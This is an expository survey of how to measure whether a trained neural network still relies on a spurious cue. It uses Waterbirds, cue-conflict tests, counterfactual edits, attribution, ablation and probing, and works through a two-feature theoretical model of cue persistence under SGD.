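# Measuring whether a trained network still relies on a spurious cue: cue-conflict tests, counterfactual edits, attribution and ablation

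## What residual reliance on a spurious cue means and how it is measured

A neural network trained on labelled examples can use any property that helps predict the label, including properties that have nothing to do with what the label means. Waterbirds is a popular image dataset for studying this problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing birds from one photo collection in front of water or land scenery from another. The network has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can label most of the training images correctly from the background alone.

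The bird determines the label and is therefore the *core feature*. The background correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, which makes it a *spurious cue*, or *shortcut*. A duck on a lake is an *aligned input*: the cue points to the correct label. A duck in a forest is a *conflict input*, because the cue points to a wrong one. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, give the training counts:

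| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (aligned) | 184 (conflict) |
| Waterbird | 56 (conflict) | 1,057 (aligned) |

The background points to the correct label in 4,555 of the 4,795 images. That share is the *correlation strength*, λ, and here it is about 0.95. With two balanced classes, λ = 0.5 means no correlation at all. At λ = 1 the training set contains no conflict inputs, and nothing in the data tells the network which of the two features it should use. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, write the same quantity into a recipe for generating data,

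$$\mathcal{D}_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{diff}},$$

where each example comes with probability λ from the inputs on which cue and core feature agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. They consider only λ ≥ 0.5, since a cue that is usually wrong carries as much information as one that is usually right, with the sign reversed.

Average accuracy is a poor guide in this setting. A classifier that used the background and nothing else would label 95% of the training images correctly and get every conflict image wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split the data into groups, one for each pair of label $y$ and cue value $a$ (four groups in Waterbirds), and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

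$$\text{WGA} = \min_{(y,a)} \text{Acc}(y,a).$$

The background-only classifier scores zero on this measure. The worst group is usually one of the conflict groups.

The cue in Waterbirds is clearly spurious because the dataset's makers pasted it in. When a cue hasn't been planted, someone has to decide whether it is spurious. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe the problem as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". In one of their examples, a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and its prediction changes when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant". The names indicate genre, and whether genre should influence the prediction depends on the program's purpose. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) avoid this question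 by planting the cue. They insert one arbitrarily chosen actor's name into positive film reviews and another into negative ones, then train a language model to classify the sentiment. Only a few reviews contain a planted name, so the counterpart of λ is the share of those reviews in which the name points to the correct label, which they call the purity ratio.

### Why the question arises

Networks often learn the easy cue first and the core feature later. In Waterbirds, for example, a network that has learned the background is right on 95% of the training images, and most of the error that training can still reduce comes from the 240 conflict images. Training on those images pushes the network to learn the bird, but much less strongly to unlearn the background, which still matches the label in the other 95%. Qiu and colleagues find that networks can retain spurious features after learning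 the core feature.

If worst-group accuracy rises late in training, the network may have switched from using the background to using the bird, or it may now use both. *Residual reliance* is the effect the cue still has on the network's output after the network has learned the core feature. *Full replacement* is the claim that the network now uses the core feature and no longer uses the cue at all.

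### Preference, reliance, transmission and storage

A simple hypothetical network is enough to distinguish four questions that writers on this subject often conflate. The network adds its evidence into one score and outputs "waterbird" when the score is positive. The bird contributes +5 for a waterbird and −5 for a landbird, and the background contributes +1 for water and −1 for land.

*Cue preference* describes which of two features decides the prediction when they disagree. For a waterbird over land, the bird contributes 5 and the background contributes −1, so the score is 4, which is positive and correct. The bird decides the prediction on every conflict input of this kind, and worst-group accuracy is 100%.

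*Reliance* is how much the output changes when the cue changes. Moving the same waterbird from land to water raises its score from 4 to 6. The label stays the same, but the background still affects the score. The background can also change the label. If fog reduces the bird's contribution from 5 to 0.5, a waterbird over land scores −0.5 and the network classifies it as a landbird. A network can therefore always prefer the core feature and still have residual reliance on the cue.

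The difference between the two notions has been most public in the dispute over whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture, although texture there is a predictive feature, not a purely spurious one. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that images with conflicting cues show which cue dominates, but do not directly show how much the recognition of ordinary images depends on either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cue may win a conflict because it is more salient. A network may also depend heavily on a feature that loses such conflicts. Both papers measure reliance by lost accuracy. Residual reliance is broader because it also includes score changes that leave every label unchanged.

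*Causal transmission* concerns whether a particular component inside the network (a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the space of activations) carries the cue's effect to the output. The total effect can hide this because the effects of different components can cancel. For example, if one component adds 1 to the score for water and another subtracts 1, swapping the background leaves the score unchanged, although both components respond to the background and write to the output. Such questions belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

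*Storage* means only that the cue is present in the activations and that some other program could read it out. A layer may hold information about the background simply because the picture contains a background, even if nothing after that layer uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) argues that being able to extract information from a network is no evidence for or against the network's use of it.

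If the cue wins conflicts, the output must depend on it. If the output depends on the cue, some component must transmit it, and a component can transmit only what the activations contain. These implications don't hold in reverse, so finding the cue in the activations tells us little about whether the output depends on it. Showing that the cue is absent from the activations would establish that the output doesn't depend on it, but absence is hard to show.

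### What each family of measures changes and records

*Cue-conflict tests* measure reliance without modifying the network. The researcher collects or builds conflict inputs and records how often the predictions follow the core feature and how often they follow the cue. Besides worst-group accuracy, Lu and Ji compute a conflict shortcut rate, the share of conflict inputs that the network gives the label the cue points to. This rate equals the error rate on conflict inputs when there are two classes, but with more classes it separates errors that match the cue from other errors.

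*Suppression* means weakening one type of information in the input and measuring how much accuracy falls. Burgert and colleagues smooth an image to reduce texture, shuffle its patches to break up shape, or turn it grey to remove colour, then report the remaining accuracy as a fraction of the original. The loss depends not only on the network but also on how much useful information the operation destroyed, and Jiang and colleagues focus on this complication.

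A *counterfactual edit* changes the cue and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. For example, it might put the same bird on a different background or change the actor named in a review. The researcher records whether the predicted label changes and how much the score moves. Eshuijs and colleagues measure the score as the *logit difference*, which is the network's raw score for one label minus its raw score for the other. This measure detects shifts too small to change the prediction.

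*Attribution methods* score how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to a prediction. Many use the network's gradients or activations and need no edited input. The researcher then records how much of the total score falls on the cue, such as the background or the actor's name.

*Ablation* replaces the activation of an internal component with a value that does not carry its information, such as zero or an average over many inputs, and measures the change in output. Almost any damage to a network changes its output somewhat, so the effect needs to be compared with that of a control ablation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compare ablating a chosen set of features with ablating the same number of random ones. Elazar and colleagues use a similar control when they remove a property from a layer's activations, comparing the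 result with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions.

*Activation patching* is more specific, because the replacement value comes from another input, usually a counterfactual edit of the first. The researcher runs the network on the original review, then on the review with the neutral name, and stores the activations from the second run. A third run uses the original review again but replaces one activation with its stored counterpart. If the logit difference moves far towards its value for the edited review, the patched component carries much of the name's effect. Eshuijs and colleagues use a refinement called path patching, which also controls which later components receive the substituted activation.

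In *probing*, the researcher leaves the network unchanged and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the cue from the network's activations. The probe's accuracy on new inputs measures *decodability*. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is gone, since a more flexible probe may still predict the cue.

*Restoration tests* make a small change to the network or its activations and record whether the cue's influence returns. Lu and Ji find the direction that separates the two backgrounds among birds of one class, amplify each image's own component along it, and pass the result to the original final layer. The cue's influence has returned if the network again makes errors that follow the background. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) train a small network to stop reporting one feature, then reset a single bias, a constant added before the output,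 to its earlier value. They insist on also testing inputs without the feature, because an output that rises for every input does not detect the feature.

### Four claims that "full replacement" may mean

Someone who says that a network has replaced the cue with the core feature may be making any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Predictions follow the core feature on conflict inputs.
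2. Outputs do not change when someone edits the cue.
3. No internal component passes the cue on to the output.
4. No small change to the network can bring the cue back into use.

The claim about conflict inputs is true of the imaginary network above, with 5 for the bird and 1 for the background, even though that network still uses the background. The claim would stay true as long as no test image contained a hard-to-see bird.

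Veitch and colleagues give the claim about edits an exact form, which they call *counterfactual invariance*. Let $Z$ be the cue and $X(z)$ the input as it would have been with the cue set to $z$ and everything else unchanged. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } z, z'.$$

The condition applies to each input separately, so edits that raise the score on half of the images and lower it on the other half violate it, even if the average does not change. Whether the condition holds also depends on whether $f$ is the network's label or its score. On clear pictures, the imaginary network's labels stay the same, but its scores still shift by 2. Scores are the stricter and better choice for a claim that the network no longer uses the cue at all. In practice, the condition is hard to test because ordinary data never contain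 both versions of an input, so someone has to make the second version without changing anything else.

A network's output can stay the same when the cue changes even if two components use the cue, as long as their effects cancel. The effects may cancel on the tested inputs but not on unusual ones. The claim that no internal component uses the cue rules this out, but it is hard to support because it covers every component and every combination of components, while an ablation study covers only those that researchers thought to examine.

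The claim that no small change can revive the cue is about availability, meaning whether the network could easily use the cue again, rather than whether it uses the cue now. If the signal from the background still reaches a unit near the output, but a bias keeps that unit inactive on every input, the background has no effect on any prediction and the network satisfies the other three claims. Raising the bias may restore the effect. Samanta and colleagues therefore treat a small output, a recoverable signal and a weakened internal contribution as different outcomes. A cue can also be stored in the network without being available. Lu and Ji distinguish cues that a probe can read but the original classifier can no longer use from cues whose influence they can switch back on.

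The strength of this last claim depends on what counts as "small". With enough new pictures and training, almost any network could learn the background afresh, regardless of what it had kept. A restoration result is therefore informative only if the report states which parameters could change, by how much, and on what data. Researchers do not need to answer the availability question to find out whether the network's present predictions depend on the background, but the answer matters much more to anyone who plans to train the network further.

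## Theory: a two-feature network in which the remaining reliance is known exactly

We chose the weights in the imaginary bird classifier, 5 for the bird and 1 for the background, for convenience. In a real network, training sets the weights and we can't simply read them off, so when two measures of residual reliance disagree, we can't easily tell which is wrong. Qiu and colleagues study a network simple enough that the training loss determines how much weight the cue should have. From that weight, we can calculate the value each measure would give.

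### A dataset with an adjustable cue

Each input is a list of $n$ entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the value of the core feature $f_c$, which depends on $c$ of the entries. The cue $f_s$ depends on $s$ other entries and has correlation strength λ. The remaining entries are noise. Both functions return +1 or −1, and because they depend on different entries, it is easy to change one without changing the other.

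Qiu and colleagues use two kinds of function. A *parity* function multiplies its entries together, so it returns −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Parity gives a learner no partial credit: someone who knows all the entries but one still can't predict the answer better than chance. A *threshold staircase* function adds up

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

and returns +1 if the sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Here the first entry alone already predicts the answer to some extent, and a network can improve on it one term at a time. The number of entries, $d$, is the function's degree. Learning time grows exponentially with the degree for parities and polynomially for staircases. An "easy" cue is then a function of the same kind as the core feature but of lower degree. In the main experiments λ is 0.9, and the cue and core feature have degrees 4 and 10 for parity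 and 7 and 14 for staircases.

The network has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries, sets it to zero if it is negative, multiplies it by an output weight, and adds the result to the output. Qiu and colleagues train both sets of weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the cross-entropy loss. They draw fresh examples at every step, so the network can't succeed by memorising a fixed training set.

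### What the trained networks did

To track learning, Qiu and colleagues test the network on inputs where the cue and the core feature agree exactly half the time. They compute the *core correlation*, the average product of $f_c$ and the predicted label, which is 1 for a network that always follows the core feature and 0 for one that always follows the cue. They then count the training epochs until the core correlation reaches 0.95.

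A correlated cue delayed that point. Simpler cues generally caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. Correlation strength made little difference up to about λ = 0.8 but a large difference above it. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. With parities, the network went through a clear early period of following only the cue, whereas with staircases it learned both features at the same time.

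The network learned the two features in different neurons. Some neurons developed large weights on the cue's entries early in training, and almost all of them kept those weights. The core feature emerged later, in neurons that had not learned the cue. The mean last-layer weight was 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for cue neurons in the parity task, and 1.38 and 0.77 in the staircase task.

Whether the cue neurons lasted depended on λ. When λ was high, their total weight stayed high long after the network had learned the core feature, and a newly trained last layer could still recover the cue from the hidden neurons. Adding a penalty on large weights did not change this. Near λ = 0.6, their total weight fell and the cue became harder to recover as the network learned the core feature.

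### Why the cue should persist

The paper's theory covers parities and starts with the first training step. The gradient for the cue's entries is then proportional to λ − ½ and the gradient for the core feature's entries is proportional to ½, which favours the core feature. But each gradient also contains a factor that is divided by roughly $\sqrt{n}$ for every extra entry in the function. When the cue has 4 entries and the core feature has 10, this factor favours the cue by roughly $n^3$, so the network learns the cue first.

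As long as the network knows only the cue, the best output it can give is

$$h_s(x) = \log\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right) f_s(x).$$

The sigmoid function $\varphi(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns this raw score, or logit, into a probability. At λ = 0.9 the logit is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the direction of the cue, which gives a probability of 90%, exactly how often the cue is right.

The network learns the core feature more slowly once it has learned the cue. Training with cross-entropy changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. An untrained network assigns the wrong label 0.5 on every input. A network that has learned the cue at λ = 0.9 assigns it 0.1 on aligned inputs, which make up 90% of the data, and 0.9 on the 10% that are conflict inputs, for an average of 0.18. The weight updates towards the core feature are therefore 0.36 times as large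 as they would be without the cue. The general factor is 4λ(1−λ), which is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.64 at λ = 0.8 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. This fits the sharp increase in training time at high λ.

The cue neurons don't switch to the core feature later either. Qiu and colleagues show that if each of a neuron's weights on the cue's entries is larger than all its weights on the core entries combined, the gradient on those core weights is zero. The proof assumes that separate neurons already compute the core feature and give it equal weight on every input.

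They make the same assumption in their account of persistence. The network is a sum of two subnetworks with no neurons in common, and each contributes a fixed amount for its feature:

$$h(x) = \gamma_c f_c(x) + \gamma_s f_s(x).$$

The number $\gamma_c$ is the weight of the core feature and $\gamma_s$ is the weight of the cue. Residual reliance in this model is simply $\gamma_s$. The correct label's lead over the wrong one, called the margin, is $\gamma_c+\gamma_s$ on aligned inputs and $\gamma_c-\gamma_s$ on conflict inputs. The average loss is therefore

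$$L = -\lambda \log \varphi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log\varphi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

### The cue weight that minimises the loss

Qiu and colleagues find the best $\gamma_s$ for a given $\gamma_c$ numerically and plot it. The following derivation is a calculation made here from their loss, and it does not appear in their paper. Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\gamma_s$ to zero gives

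$$\lambda\,\bigl[1-\varphi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)\bigr] = (1-\lambda)\,\bigl[1-\varphi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)\bigr].$$

The left bracket contains the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label on aligned inputs, and the right bracket contains the corresponding probability on conflict inputs. At λ = 0.9, aligned inputs are nine times as common as conflict inputs. The best cue weight therefore makes the wrong-label probability nine times as high on conflict inputs as on aligned inputs, so that the pull of the aligned inputs towards a larger weight exactly balances the pull of the conflict inputs towards a smaller one.

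Writing $r = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$ and solving the resulting quadratic equation for $e^{\gamma_s}$ gives

$$e^{\gamma_s} = a + \sqrt{a^2 + r}, \qquad a = \frac{r-1}{2e^{\gamma_c}}.$$

At $\gamma_c = 0$ the right-hand side equals $r$, so $\gamma_s = \ln r$, in agreement with the formula for a network that knows only the cue. As $\gamma_c$ grows, $a$ shrinks to zero and $\gamma_s$ falls steadily towards $\tfrac12\ln r$. For λ = 0.9, where $r = 9$, the values are:

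| Core weight $\gamma_c$ | Best cue weight $\gamma_s$ | Conflict accuracy | Change in logit when the cue flips | Cue's share of the logit, aligned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0% | 4.39 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0% | 3.14 | 61% |
| 1.42 | 1.42 | tie | 2.83 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 100% | 2.22 | 18% |
| 15 | 1.10 | 100% | 2.20 | 7% |

The limit is ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10, half of the best cue weight before the network has learned any of the core feature. For every λ above 0.5, the best cue weight likewise falls towards half of its starting value and never below it, however well the network learns the core feature. It falls from 0.41 to 0.20 at λ = 0.6, and from 4.60 to 2.30 at λ = 0.99. The best cue weight is zero only at λ = 0.5.

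These values partly explain the experimental result near λ = 0.6. A cue weight of 0.20 is small and easy to miss, so the model also predicts little remaining reliance. It doesn't explain why the cue became harder to read from the hidden neurons, because it assumes that $f_s$ is computed perfectly throughout and that only its weight varies.

### What each measure would report

Accuracy on conflict inputs depends only on whether $\gamma_c$ is larger than $\gamma_s$. The two are equal when

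$$\gamma_c = \gamma_s = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(\frac{3\lambda-1}{1-\lambda}\right),$$

which is 1.42 at λ = 0.9. Below that value the network gets every conflict input wrong, and above it the network gets every one right. Worst-group accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at the same point. A researcher watching only this number would see an abrupt switch from the cue to the core feature. The cue's weight does nothing abrupt at all. It is 1.42 at the jump and falls by only another 22%, however long training continues.

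Flipping the cue at $\gamma_c = 5$ moves the logit without changing any predicted label, as in the imaginary bird classifier. The logit moves by about 2.2, which multiplies the odds of the wrong label by about nine. The wrong label's probability rises from 0.2% on an aligned input to 2.0% on the corresponding conflict input.

Erasing the cue is less informative if the researcher records only accuracy. With the cue's term set to zero, the sign of the output matches the core feature for any $\gamma_c$ above zero, even at $\gamma_c = 1$, where the intact network follows the cue on every conflict input. At that value, erasing the cue would raise accuracy on the training mix from 90% to 100%, so a researcher who measured reliance by lost accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network did not depend on the cue. Weakening the core feature is more informative. At $\gamma_c = 5$, the network starts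 to misclassify conflict inputs once less than about 22% of the core feature's contribution is left.

A natural way to attribute a sum is to credit each feature with its own term. The cue's credit then settles at 1.10. But many attribution scores are reported as shares of a total, and the cue's share keeps falling, from 50% at the crossing to 18% at $\gamma_c = 5$ and 7% at $\gamma_c = 15$. Nearly all of the fall after $\gamma_c = 5$ comes from growth in the core feature's weight, so a shrinking share is weak evidence that a network is ceasing to rely on the cue.

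Ablating the cue neurons at $\gamma_c = 5$ reduces the margin on aligned inputs from 6.11 to 5 and increases it on conflict inputs from 3.89 to 5. Accuracy remains 100% in both groups. Ablation moves the logit half as far as flipping the cue does, because it removes the cue's term, whereas a flip reverses the term's sign. Whether the loss rises or falls depends on the test data. On the training mix, ablation raises the loss from 0.0040 to 0.0067, so minimizing the training loss favors keeping the cue neurons. On a mix with equal numbers of aligned and conflict inputs, ablation lowers the loss from 0.0112 to 0.0067. These results depend on the cue having a single route to the output. In real networks, redundant components can hide the effect of an ablation.

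A probe would find the cue at every stage, since the cue neurons compute it perfectly regardless of their output weight. Retraining the last layer on balanced data amounts to setting λ to 0.5, for which the best cue weight is zero. When Qiu and colleagues did this, the cue neurons' mean weight fell to 0.01, although the neurons did not change.

Of the four claims that "full replacement" may mean, the network satisfies the one about predictions on conflict inputs once $\gamma_c$ passes 1.42. It never satisfies the claim that editing the cue leaves its outputs unchanged, unless "outputs" means only labels, and it never satisfies the claim that no component transmits the cue.

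### Does the cue weight tend to zero?

Qiu and colleagues state that $\gamma_s$ tends to 0 as $\gamma_c$ tends to infinity. They attribute persistence to the fact that real training stops before $\gamma_c$ gets that far, and they suggest $\gamma_c = 15$ as a practical upper bound. The calculation gives a different limit. For large $\gamma_c$, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx e^{-\gamma_c}\left[\lambda e^{-\gamma_s} + (1-\lambda)e^{\gamma_s}\right].$$

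The core weight appears only in the factor outside the brackets. Increasing it reduces the loss on aligned and conflict inputs in the same proportion, so it no longer affects which $\gamma_s$ minimizes the loss. The expression in brackets is smallest at $\gamma_s = \tfrac12\ln r$, however long training continues.

As $\gamma_c$ grows, the cue's share of the logit and its effect on the predicted probability do go to zero. The share shrinks because the cue contributes a constant 1.10 to a growing total. At $\gamma_c = 15$, flipping the cue changes the wrong label's probability from about one in ten million to about nine in ten million. At infinite $\gamma_c$ the loss is zero for any finite $\gamma_s$, so it no longer determines $\gamma_s$. The paper's statement is reasonable for the share or the probability, but not for the weight. The correction strengthens the case for persistence, since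 the cue would keep its weight even with unlimited training. It also agrees with the paper's conclusion that the weights on the cue tend to settle at significant values when λ is high.

Results on linear classifiers are consistent with this. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyses gradient descent on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The weights grow like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, along the direction that gives the largest margin. For almost all datasets, the rest of the weight vector stays bounded. In the two-margin model, the direction of largest margin is the core feature alone, so $\gamma_c$ corresponds to the growing part and $\gamma_s$ to the bounded remainder. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) finds that the ratio of the cue's weight to the core feature's weight in such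 a classifier can decay as slowly as $1/\ln t$. The ratio $\gamma_s/\gamma_c$ decays at this rate if $\gamma_s$ levels off at a nonzero constant while $\gamma_c$ grows like $\ln t$. The cue's share therefore vanishes eventually, but this may take impractically long.

### What the 2026 XOR theorem proves

The two-margin model assumes that the network splits into a cue part and a core part. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which analyses ordinary SGD on both layers of a two-layer network from random initial weights. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two input entries, so it depends on whether they differ, and the cue is a third entry. Their λ is the share of conflict inputs, which is 1 − λ in the notation used so far.

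The theorem applies when the correlation is so extreme that the share of conflict inputs shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of entries $d$ grows. Training runs for about as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR without the cue. With high probability, the trained network then follows the cue on almost every input, with accuracy of at least $1-d^{-C}$ on aligned inputs and at most $d^{-C}$ on conflict inputs, for some constant $C$.

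The correlation has to be extreme because LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires the cue's weights to keep growing throughout the period they study, so that they increasingly suppress the core feature. The weights grow exponentially at first. Later, their growth at each step is proportional to λ − φ($\bar\gamma$), where λ is again the aligned share and $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the cue provides. Growth stops when φ($\bar\gamma$) = λ, that is, at $\bar\gamma = \ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, the value that Qiu and colleagues derive for a network that has learned only the cue (2.20 at λ = 0.9). With a fixed share of conflict inputs, growth would stop too early for the proof.

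The theorem therefore establishes that the network learns the cue first and that the cue can prevent it from learning the core feature. It doesn't address whether the cue stays after the network has learned the core feature, because under its conditions the network hasn't learned it. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 entries and small networks. When conflict inputs were common enough, the cue's weights rose and then fell, several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and the network split into separate cue and core neurons. The cue did not disappear completely even with a weaker correlation. The two-margin model also predicts a rise followed by an incomplete fall, although the simulations track individual neurons' weights, not $\gamma_s$.

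They also prove a result about a single idealised neuron at constant λ. If the cue's weight starts at its equilibrium, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

and eventually overtakes it. The rate is 0.19 at λ = 0.6, 0.40 at λ = 0.9 and 0.09 at λ = 0.99. It is odd that the core feature grows faster at 0.9 than at 0.6, when Qiu and colleagues found that correlation only slows it down. The reason is that both features share one output weight in this neuron, so a stronger cue also amplifies the core feature's gradient. Separate subnetworks would not have this coupling. The argument also holds the cue's weight fixed while the core feature catches up, so it can't show where the cue ends up. Persistence at constant λ still rests on experiments, simulations and the two-margin calculation, and neither paper has a theorem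 for it.

### Where the assumptions fail in larger networks

**Additivity.** A network with more layers can let the background change how it processes the bird. For two features with values +1 and −1, the most general logit is

$$b + \gamma_c f_c + \gamma_s f_s + \gamma_x f_c f_s,$$

and the last term represents an interaction. With $\gamma_s = \gamma_x = 0.55$, flipping the cue moves the logit by 2.2 for one class and not at all for the other. No single number then describes the residual reliance, and a researcher who tested only the second class would find none. In language data it may not even be possible to define two separate features. Qiu and colleagues note that in two standard text datasets the cue is a word or words that also contribute to the meaning, so removing a negative word can change the correct label.

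**Disjoint subnetworks.** Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the two groups of neurons stay separate, but they find the same separation in a four-layer network trained on staircases. They also took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, and trained one new last layer on Waterbirds to predict the bird and another to predict the background. The first relied on 135 neurons and the second on 72, with 6 in common. This suggests separation, but it shows which neurons are useful to each new layer, and a neuron that responds to both bird and background could still receive a large weight in only one of them. If such neurons are common, ablating the "cue neurons" also damages the core feature. The image networks that learned the core feature had also been helped by pretraining on other photographs. A network trained on Waterbirds from random initial weights failed to learn the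 bird at all.

The model gives the core feature the same $\gamma_c$ in every example, whereas real birds may be partly hidden or blurred. If $\gamma_c$ varies, conflict accuracy rises gradually as the bird comes to outweigh the background on more inputs. The best single cue weight also changes, and at λ = 0.9 it lies between 1.10, which suits the clearest pictures, and 2.20, which suits pictures in which the bird is invisible. Hard examples therefore favour a larger cue weight than the table suggests. Like the fog in the bird example, they can also turn residual reliance into errors on conflict inputs, which never happens in the model once $\gamma_c$ has passed the crossing.

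**A stable cue subnetwork.** The calculation assumes that the cue neurons stay in place and that their weight is always the best one for the current $\gamma_c$. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) explicitly departs from both assumptions. Its experiments use Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the cue. In a fully connected network trained with a large learning rate, a neuron's use of the colour built up and then dropped sharply after a single large update. The paper presumes that errors on conflict inputs caused such updates.

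The optimiser matters too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trains a three-layer network on the Boolean dataset of Qiu and colleagues, once with SGD and once with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. After training with Adam, the core feature was easier to decode from the network and the cue was harder. The loss is the same in both cases, so it alone can't determine how much of the cue a network keeps. Networks may also lose features for reasons unrelated to spurious correlation. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) studies two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and derives conditions under which long training erases a feature the network has already learned. Larger initial weights in the second layer make this less likely.

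## Tests on inputs where the cue and the label disagree

In the worked model, accuracy on conflict inputs jumped from 0% to 100% while the cue kept most of its weight. For a real network, where that weight is unknown, researchers usually start by measuring this accuracy. They get conflict inputs either by selecting test examples that pair a label with the wrong cue, such as waterbirds over land, or by making images in which two features point to different classes.

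### Conflict groups in a test set

Sagawa and colleagues designed Waterbirds with this measurement in mind. In the test set, unlike the training set, half the birds in each class have land backgrounds and half have water backgrounds. With the training proportions, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would have had land backgrounds, too few for a good estimate.

Their other two datasets offer no such control, because the conflict examples occur naturally. In CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, the label is whether the person is blond and the cue is gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the network has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is more common in contradictions.

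On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way for 300 epochs. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds over land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. Conflict accuracy on the training images therefore can't show whether the network relies on the background here, since it can fit 56 pictures without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

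The 60.0% accuracy is also ambiguous, because the network may have followed the background or may have found waterbirds hard to recognise anywhere. Accuracy on waterbirds over water would help separate these explanations, and the published averages allow a rough estimate of it if the worst group is waterbirds over land, as it usually is. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, so this group makes up 1.2% of the average, and its errors account for about 0.5 of the 2.7 percentage points of total error. Waterbirds over water make up 22% of the average, so even if all the other errors were on them, the network would have misclassified only about 10% of them. Accuracy on waterbirds is therefore at least 30 points lower over land than over water. If the birds on the two backgrounds are otherwise alike, the background must be responsible for that difference.

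A low score can also come from a shortage of one class. In CelebA's training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it answered "not blond" for everyone, so it would misclassify blond women as well as blond men. Low accuracy on blond men may therefore partly reflect the rarity of blond hair. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested the effect of class balancing when retraining only the last layer of networks on four datasets. Balancing only the classes gave, on average, 94% of the worst-group accuracy that they got from balancing the groups. Retraining without class balancing gave 76%.

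LaBonte and colleagues also note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so a few of the answers counted as errors are correct. They describe the hypothesis behind last-layer retraining, that a network with low worst-group accuracy has often learned the core feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer. If this is right, a low score doesn't show that the network has failed to learn to recognize the bird.

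### Images that combine two cues

Shape and texture both help identify an object, so when a test sets them against each other to see which one a network relies on more, neither cue is wrong and the image has no correct label. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another and recorded which of the two the prediction matched. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which were the standard type of image classifier at the time. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

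Their simpler experiments used silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the CNNs did much worse than people. But a network trained on photographs may do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so this result couldn't establish that the networks relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues wanted images that looked more like photographs and still contained a conflict. They made them as follows:

1. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle.
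2. They collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals these showed skin or fur, and for manufactured objects they showed many copies side by side.
3. They checked that all four networks in the study recognised every source image.
4. They combined pairs by style transfer, a procedure that keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface patterns of another.

They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture category, which gives 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so the analysis leaves them out. If $n_s$ predictions match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

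$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

The shape bias calculation leaves out predictions that match neither the shape nor the texture. Human participants had a shape bias of 95.9%. The ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant" for an image of a cat with elephant skin.

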